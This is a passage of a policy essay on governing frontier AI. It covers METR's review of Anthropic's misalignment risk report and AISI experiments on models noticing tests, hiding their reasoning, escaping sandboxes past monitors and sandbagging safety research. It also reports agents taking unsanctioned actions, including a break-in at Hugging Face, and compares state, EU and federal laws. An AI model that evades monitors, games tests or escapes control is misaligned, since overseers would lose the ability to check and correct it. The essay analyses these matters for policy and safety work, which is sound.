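| Accident | Cost of precaution | Expected harm prevented | Company's expected saving | Worth it to the company? |
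|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million, always discovered | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1 million | Yes |
| $20 million, discovered one time in ten | $0.5 million | $1 million | $0.1 million | No |
| $2 trillion, always discovered | $200 million | $1 billion | $25 million | No |

The $200 million program is worth five times its cost to society, and a court would call the company careless for omitting it. But the company would pay at most $50 billion for a $2 trillion catastrophe, so it would be spending $200 million to reduce its expected liability by $25 million. Executives have other motives, including their reputations and their own survival. The response to the July incidents shows that these motives matter a lot, although they matter less when a competitor is a month behind.

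Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse to deal with this. In the example, the expected yearly harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, of which the company faces only $50 million. If the company could also expect one provable near miss every ten years, each would have to cost it $19.5 billion to make up the difference. The company could pay that, but the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, which would usually limit them to less than $200 million for a $20 million break-in. A court would also have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that had not happened, and after-the-fact enforcement was supposed to avoid that guesswork.

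Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for the risk every year instead of after the disaster. American nuclear plants must carry it, but they also need a license. The total available after a nuclear accident is at most tens of billions of dollars, and no insurer could cover a $2 trillion loss. To price coverage for even a much smaller loss, an insurer would need to know how likely the model was to cause it.

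## Proving a model safe beforehand: METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July 15. The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in October. It agreed with the rating but did not think Anthropic had shown it to be true. No regulator ordered either document, but a rule requiring developers to prove their models safe before release would produce much the same exchange, so this one gives some idea of how such a rule would work.

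### Anthropic's argument

The report covers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organization will tamper with the organization's systems or decisions and so make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might copy itself out of the company, corrupt the training data of its successors, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. The argument covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, slightly more capable overall, that only Anthropic used.

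Anthropic distinguishes the misalignment it knows about from severe misalignment it may have missed. The missed misalignment could be present almost everywhere ("pervasive") or only in particular situations ("context-dependent").

| Misalignment | Anthropic's view before counting its defenses | Would the defenses prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
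| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Most of this depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. The company had not seen severe misalignment in earlier models, in training or in its alignment tests. But that is good evidence only if a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs of misalignment.

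The company lists four ways it could be wrong. Its models might be better at hiding than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might recognize tests more often than the company thinks, and misalignment that appears only in some contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Its rating has also become less favorable since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible".

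### METR's verdict

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

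METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had rated it, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophe is reassuring whatever its aims, so METR could accept the rating without accepting most of the argument for it.

On the models' aims, Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Such a report is weak proof of safety, because its methods might give the same result for a dangerous model. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator with only that version would have been more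 reassured than METR was.

It is also becoming harder to establish the limits of what a model can do. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information to be confident. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

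METR had reached a similar split verdict in the spring. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but considered the company's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the company's original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An office that had to decide before the release would not have had that evidence.

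### Why tendencies are harder to test than skills

Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do it, but good behavior in an alignment test may mean either that the model is well aligned or that it recognized the test. In tests by Britain's AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suspecting a test does not necessarily change a model's behavior, but the institute also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

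Some arithmetic shows what this does to a test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned. A well-aligned model always passes. A misaligned one fails nine times in ten if it does not notice the test, and always passes if it does. If *a* is the chance that it notices, a misaligned model passes with probability

q = a + (1 − a) × 0.1

and the chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is

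0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

| Chance that a misaligned model notices the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 5.8% |
| 96% | 96.4% | 9.7% |

Passing the test cuts the risk from 10 percent to about 1 percent if the model never notices it is being tested, but hardly changes the risk if the model notices 96 percent of the time. The last row is pessimistic because it treats every suspicion as a successful deception, and the other inputs are invented. But a tester would need to know the real value of *a*, which is unknown, to interpret a pass.

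The break-in during AISI's own hacking tests in July has led to a real dispute of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better when the two organizations investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organizations disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested, though both have capable staff and studied the same incident. A licensing office with the same results would have to decide whether the model had improved or was being careful because it recognized a test.

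### Weaker monitoring

Testers can also look at how a model reaches its decisions. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and a second AI system can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommended this method but warned that it misses some misbehavior and might not last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 experts for AISI, concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

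凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two AISI tests. In the first, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model with this ability could also plan something without leaving a written trace. In the second test, AISI asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this when nobody asks them to.

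In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test version had its safeguards switched off.

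This evaluation tested capability, since the models were following instructions. The frequent refusals are mildly encouraging evidence about the model's tendencies. But Anthropic's argument relies on its models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mythos 5.2, which is newer than the models in the August report, got past this monitor three times as often as its predecessors.

### Poor work on safety research

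A misaligned model could also do harm without escaping. For example, it could put less than full effort into safety research across many tasks, which Anthropic's report calls "diffuse sandbagging." Researchers can plan around a model that openly refuses to help, but if it hides its lack of effort, they may mistake its poor work for evidence that an idea is bad. Anthropic concludes that its defenses would probably prevent a catastrophe of this kind. Still, a developer that uses its models to study alignment may be relying on a model whose own alignment is in doubt.

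Testers could look for sandbagging by giving a model the same coding task twice, presented once as safety research and once as ordinary product work, and comparing the results. But they would have to guess which comparison to make.

### What a security agency could add

A government tester could have more authority than METR, among other advantages. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no power over Anthropic that the company cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and similar ties might require an accountant to give up an audit. METR also works in a building that hosts some of those employees.

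METR's access has improved since its October review. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Gyges is still right about authority, because Anthropic grants this access voluntarily. CAISI, the government's testing center, has the same weakness, since it tests American models only by agreement.

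Outside scrutiny can help even before the examiner finds anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

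A government could also hire more people. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, though CAISI is much smaller. A small nonprofit would struggle to do the kind of work behind AISI's December findings for every new model.

Secrecy might be the biggest advantage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on far more access than the misalignment review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. Officials with secure buildings could store such evidence unredacted and compare it across companies. They could also keep test scenarios out of training data, and an intelligence agency presumably knows more than a nonprofit about how to build a convincing false setting.

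In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues against relying on secret verdicts. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that competitors can copy what works, scientists outside the industry can form their own views, and everyone can see which evaluators are any good. If CAISI or the NSA told the president in a classified memo that a model was aligned, nobody outside could check the reasoning. That might be tolerable if the method were well established, but experts still disagree about how to interpret the results.

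The mandate is a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Testing for hostile use takes little more than the model with its safeguards off, but testing for misalignment also takes training records, logs of internal use and reports of past incidents. Of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument, an agency concerned with adversaries would naturally check the last, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The other seven mostly concern misalignment that nobody planted. Someone would have to direct the agency to study that too, though it would have some reason to do so, because a hidden aim looks much the same from outside whether a spy planted it or it arose by accident in training.

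### Whether precaution needs a test

If no test can establish that a model is aligned, the argument for acting before harm occurs looks strong. A lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe, and not knowing whether a model is safe doesn't make it safer. The developer chose to create the risk and holds nearly all the evidence about it, so it seems fair for the developer to bear the burden of proof, as drug makers already do.

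But a drug does not act differently because it is in a trial, as an AI model might, and the FDA can tell a company what a successful trial would look like. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims about this are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove cleanly. If Congress told an official to license only aligned models, the official would have no better basis for deciding than METR had.

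Such an official could refuse every developer. Some advocates would welcome that policy, and it is at least consistent, since it treats unproven models as unsafe. But it would have kept the July models off the market even though both Anthropic and METR thought the risk was low, and the official couldn't tell a developer what evidence would end the ban. A ban on release would also leave the models running inside the lab, where most of the dangers in Anthropic's report would arise.

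Or the official could approve any model that comes with a plausible report. The public would then believe that someone had checked the model for misalignment, even though nobody could. The tests might also get worse. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. If a model worth billions of dollars had to pass a benchmark before it could be sold, its developer would have a strong reason to train for the benchmark, and might produce a model that is good at recognizing tests.

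The lack of a test for alignment is therefore a good reason not to require proof of it, but a much weaker reason not to require safeguards, which officials can check without knowing whether a model is aligned.

### Limits tied to capability

Such a rule would start with the model's capability, as METR's verdict did. A developer whose model was clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe would have no special duties. Above some threshold, the developer would have to isolate the model, log what it does, monitor it, report incidents and be able to shut it down quickly. Some state and European laws have begun to impose similar duties.

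Based on AISI's sandbox experiment, an inspector could test a monitor by telling the model to escape and counting how many attempts the monitor misses. If the rule allowed five misses in 100 attempts, a developer with the weakest sandbox and an action-only monitor would fail, because Mythos 5.2 got past the monitor in that setup 45 times in 100. The developer could build a stronger sandbox, let the monitor read the model's reasoning or give the model less access, and then try again. An inspector could also order a shutdown drill and time it.

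An inspector can easily recognize many failures of control. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts problems that included unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also put considerable grading pressure on its models' written reasoning during training, which can teach a model to write what graders like to read. An official could prohibit such agents or require disclosure of such training without a theory of alignment.

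The rule could also protect monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. *Suspicious Minds* (2026), by Winter with Cullen O'Keefe, insists that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. A legal duty to report such changes would require measurements that AISI has already shown how to make.

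This would still be a precautionary rule, but developers would have to prove that they can control the model rather than that it is aligned. Security agencies are better suited to assessing such controls than to judging a model's aims, because controls on a misaligned model resemble those on a disloyal employee.

One weakness of this approach is that somebody must decide when a model crosses the threshold, and METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether the July models had. Another is that the company can change the thresholds, as Anthropic did in the August report with two of them, for automating research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it should not decide alone.

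A model that deliberately failed to escape would also make a weak monitor look strong. A shutdown duty helps only if someone notices a reason to use it. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August, long after a shutdown could have stopped it.

Limits tied to capability can therefore work only while testers can tell roughly what a model can do and monitors catch most of what it tries. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. If a developer's controls kept failing the inspector's tests, the rule would stop the developer from using the model, much as a ban would, but the developer would know what to fix.

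## Rules written for safety: state laws, the EU and bills in Congress

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Its stated purpose is safety, as is that of similar laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union. None of these laws is justified by a foreign threat, so they are a useful standard for judging the federal security measures.

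### California's SB 53

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties. Most of the law applies only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version set that figure at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's supporters gave up the lower revenue threshold and the audits to reduce opposition.

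SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
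- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore includes loss of control, and only the weapons clause necessarily involves a person with a bad purpose.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The company sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

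The law sets no minimum standard for any of these protections. Each company writes its own standard and breaks the law only if it fails to follow that standard. It can also lower the standard, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise of security against state-level thieves in February 2026 without violating SB 53, provided it explained why.

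When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the release. Like the reports under Biden's order, the summary would not have to delay the release, even if it warned of danger.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and seems to have done far less than $1 billion in damage. It could still have counted under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably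 have argued that it did not have to report the break-in.

The whistleblower rules are stronger. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. These protections matter for misalignment because most of the evidence is inside the lab, and the federal security measures include nothing equivalent.

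The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and the penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General".

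SB 53 also makes exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, such as one with the Pentagon.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version lacks whistleblower protections and third-party audits but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and has broad power to make rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements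 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power may matter more than the 72-hour deadline, because the department can respond to changes in the technology without waiting for the legislature.

The negotiations also removed the act's most precautionary clause. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

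In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a company has kept its own commitments (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). They would catch a developer that promised strict monitoring and didn't do it, but not one that had promised very little.

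The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the hardware they run on. Developers must reduce the risks, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to describe and follow their own plans for doing so. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

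From August 2026, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. The act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes, so the EU deliberately keeps its AI safety rules separate from national-security rules.

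### The December 2025 order against state laws

President Trump tried to stop the spread of state AI laws with an executive order of December 11, 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states, and called for a national law to replace state rules.

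Only Congress or a court can displace a state statute, not an executive order, and SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and signed amendments to the act the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with its own law in July. The order may have discouraged other states, but all three laws remain law. In March, Senator Brian Schatz introduced a bill to cancel the order and deny it funding. LegisLetter's *S. 4216* (2026) shows that the bill has not moved past committee.

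### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published seven weeks earlier, so the break-in did not inspire it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft also covered matters such as workforce training and international standards. The bill kept the part on frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced.

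The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows much of SB 53, including its treatment of evasion of control as a catastrophic risk. But it would count a loss of control or a theft of weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and would give developers 72 hours to report it. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If that was a loss of control, the bill would have required a report by July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline, had it applied, would have fallen on July 20, after the break-in.

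Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. That organization would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company, and would report at least every six months.

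"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute proposed nearly the same test in 2023, but as a condition for approval. Under the bill, developers would not need a verifier's approval to release a model. They would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations in writing, and future regulations could require them to carry those recommendations out. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had checked proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but they would have the same difficulty as METR in judging whether a model is aligned.

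The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days before completing that finding. The order would have to describe the danger, any fix that would make the model safe enough and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could challenge it in court. Violations could cost $10 million a day and, if willful, lead to prison.

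Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic had none of these protections, but the protections still have gaps. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June export order lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could do as much damage to a company and end before a judge could review it. The bill also defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending", so a Secretary could argue that a material risk exists today even if the disaster might be years away.

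The bill would make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems to be a response to the June letter, but might not have prevented that letter. Lutnick cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, which need not involve 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A future Secretary could give the same reason and use export law again. Anthropic would then have to persuade a court that the stated reason was not the real one.

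The bill's federal rules would replace most of the state ones. States could not impose new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers that relate to catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower protections might survive because they concern employees. The bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a second bill on the same day, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar requirement. The new bill would cover companies that sell access to models built with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

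The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act to let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But most of the incidents that would allow such an order are forms of misalignment, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct would also count if it killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage.

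Lieu justified the bill by citing the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). His bill probably would not cover either case. Anthropic's Fable 5 was answering its users' prompts when Amazon got around its safeguards, and it had not resisted anyone or caused any deaths. The Hugging Face agents were in a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet, but the model that did most of the damage was unreleased and had no customers, so it might fall outside the bill anyway. The exclusion is sensible for tests in which a model resists shutdown harmlessly, but it should not apply once the model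 affects anyone outside the test.

The duty to keep a working off switch is precautionary, but the Secretary could order its use only after determining that an incident has occurred, which makes the order a form of after-the-fact enforcement. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying it could cost the company $20 million a day.

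The bill's supporters cited both national security and safety. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wanted the government to be able to shut down AIs that "threaten national security", then mentioned human extinction. The Future of Life Institute called the power to deactivate dangerous systems a "national security necessity". Three years earlier, the institute had asked for licensing on safety grounds.

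### Amodei's and Ball's proposals

Dario Amodei's proposal is closer to ordinary product regulation. He compares frontier models to airplanes and wants them tested for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. He would have a government agency or authorized private organizations run the tests. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on one of those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the proposal on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department forced his company's models off the market.

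The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay would start at 10²⁵ operations and apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would also have to protect their weights against outsiders and insiders, a requirement that would also suit a national-security measure. Anthropic opposes any federal law that overrides state laws unless it is at least as strong as this framework. The FRONTIER Act would probably not meet that standard, since its computing threshold is ten times higher and it includes no routine authority to block a release.

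Blocking power is easiest to justify for hacking and biology. Amodei's comparison with airplanes is weakest for loss of control. Without a reliable test of alignment, an official would mostly have to judge the developer's safeguards.

Dean Ball also wants a statute, but he is at least as worried about the government as about the developers. In 2025 he proposed that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers who volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. They would presumably still be liable for what a misaligned model did by itself, so they would still have an incentive to prevent misalignment. The FRONTIER Act takes up the idea of private verifiers, but requires the largest companies to use them and gives the legal immunity to the verifiers instead. After the events of June 2026, Ball mainly demanded that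 Congress limit what officials may require before a release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure partly does this.

### Disclosure and force

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Amodei's proposal | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Safety | Safety | Safety and security | Safety, with security duties | Security |
| Covers loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
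| Covers use inside the lab | Plans and reports | Reports, outside checks and orders | Doubtful for unreleased models | Risk reports and security | Foreign employees only |
| Can stop a model | No | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, after an incident | Yes, before or after release | Yes |
| Status | In force | In committee | Introduced | Proposal | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The safety rules impose the same written duties on every developer above a threshold. They cover models that act on their own, and most of them require information about work inside the lab. Under the security measures, CAISI and the NSA can test a model themselves, whereas California receives a company's summary. Intelligence agencies can also warn a lab about spies and help it vet staff, and officials can act within hours. A state emergency office is unlikely to be able to do any of these things.

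Like the reporting duties in Biden's order, SB 53 is hardly precautionary, although it does make developers think about catastrophic risk in advance. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was precautionary, far more so than SB 53, even though the federal government rejects precautionary regulation and California is the state best known for AI safety law.

But the department had no general rule of precaution. It acted on a tip from Amazon's chief executive and left comparable models on sale. It would not have acted against a developer whose model had a worse flaw if the developer's business partners had not reported it. California's duties apply whether or not anybody complains. Precaution requires looking for dangers as well as acting against them, and California does more to look for them.

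California and the federal government could work together under existing law, because SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to federal agencies. If a developer reported that its model had deceived staff and disabled their monitoring, California could not use SB 53 to stop the model, but it could alert the Commerce Department. The department would still need a foreign threat to justify using export law.

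## Whether aiming a measure at an adversary makes it more legitimate

Defenders of the national-security measures see an advantage in requiring officials to cite a foreign threat. The requirement gives the government a purpose that almost everyone accepts, and it is supposed to limit what officials may do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Defending the country against foreign powers is an accepted task of the state, even among people who want a very small one.
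2. Congress has given the executive branch power over exports, so officials do not have to invent a power over software.
3. The threat comes from particular governments and groups, and officials need not guess what a technology might do by itself.
4. The restriction ends where the adversary does and leaves everyone else free.

Few people defend all four in one place. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to "those most accountable to the American people". Loveless defends the June order against Anthropic's models as "the system working as designed".

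### Protection from enemies and from accidents

Almost everyone agrees that the state should defend the country and that it should protect people from their neighbors' dangerous activities. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a state limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud. Even he allowed it to prohibit activities that put others at serious risk, as long as the people disadvantaged by the ban received compensation. If such a state may protect Hugging Face from a spy who steals its credentials, it may presumably also protect the company from a developer whose AI agents steal them without being told to.

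Opponents of safety rules usually complain that misalignment is speculative, whereas spies and hackers exist. That argument was stronger before the break-ins of July 2026. It is also an argument about evidence, and claims about adversaries can be just as speculative, as Lutnick's unexplained reference to foreign military intelligence showed. A security measure therefore gains a political advantage because defense is an accepted purpose, but it gains little moral advantage.

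### What Congress delegated

The argument from delegation is stronger, at least for exports. Lawfare found a plausible legal framework for the June order in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed and an elected president's appointees carry out.

But Congress also removed most of the usual checks on how they do so. Besides the exemption from public notice and comment, the 2018 act, published by govinfo, exempts nearly everything officials do under it from ordinary court review, in which judges can set aside decisions that are unreasonable or go beyond the law. The two exceptions concern penalties. A company therefore cannot bring an ordinary lawsuit against a letter it considers unjustified. It can argue that the letter violates the Constitution or that officials had no power at all to send it, but both claims are harder to win. It could also ignore the letter and contest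 the penalty, but few executives would take that risk, because a willful violation can mean up to 20 years in prison.

Letters like the one to Anthropic also face fewer checks inside the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that these letters do not need their formal approval, S&P Global reported. Congress declared a policy in the 2018 act of using export controls "only to the extent necessary", but that limit is hard for anyone outside the government to enforce without ordinary court review.

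It is also doubtful that Congress meant to delegate power over the release of models at home. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system of government approval for models would need a new statute, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Citing an adversary may help the government avoid this doctrine, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that it does not ordinarily apply to national security and foreign policy. If other judges agree, officials could have more power to restrict a model by citing China than by citing the model's own conduct, even when the practical effect is the same. That would not show that Congress had agreed to the restriction.

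### Free speech

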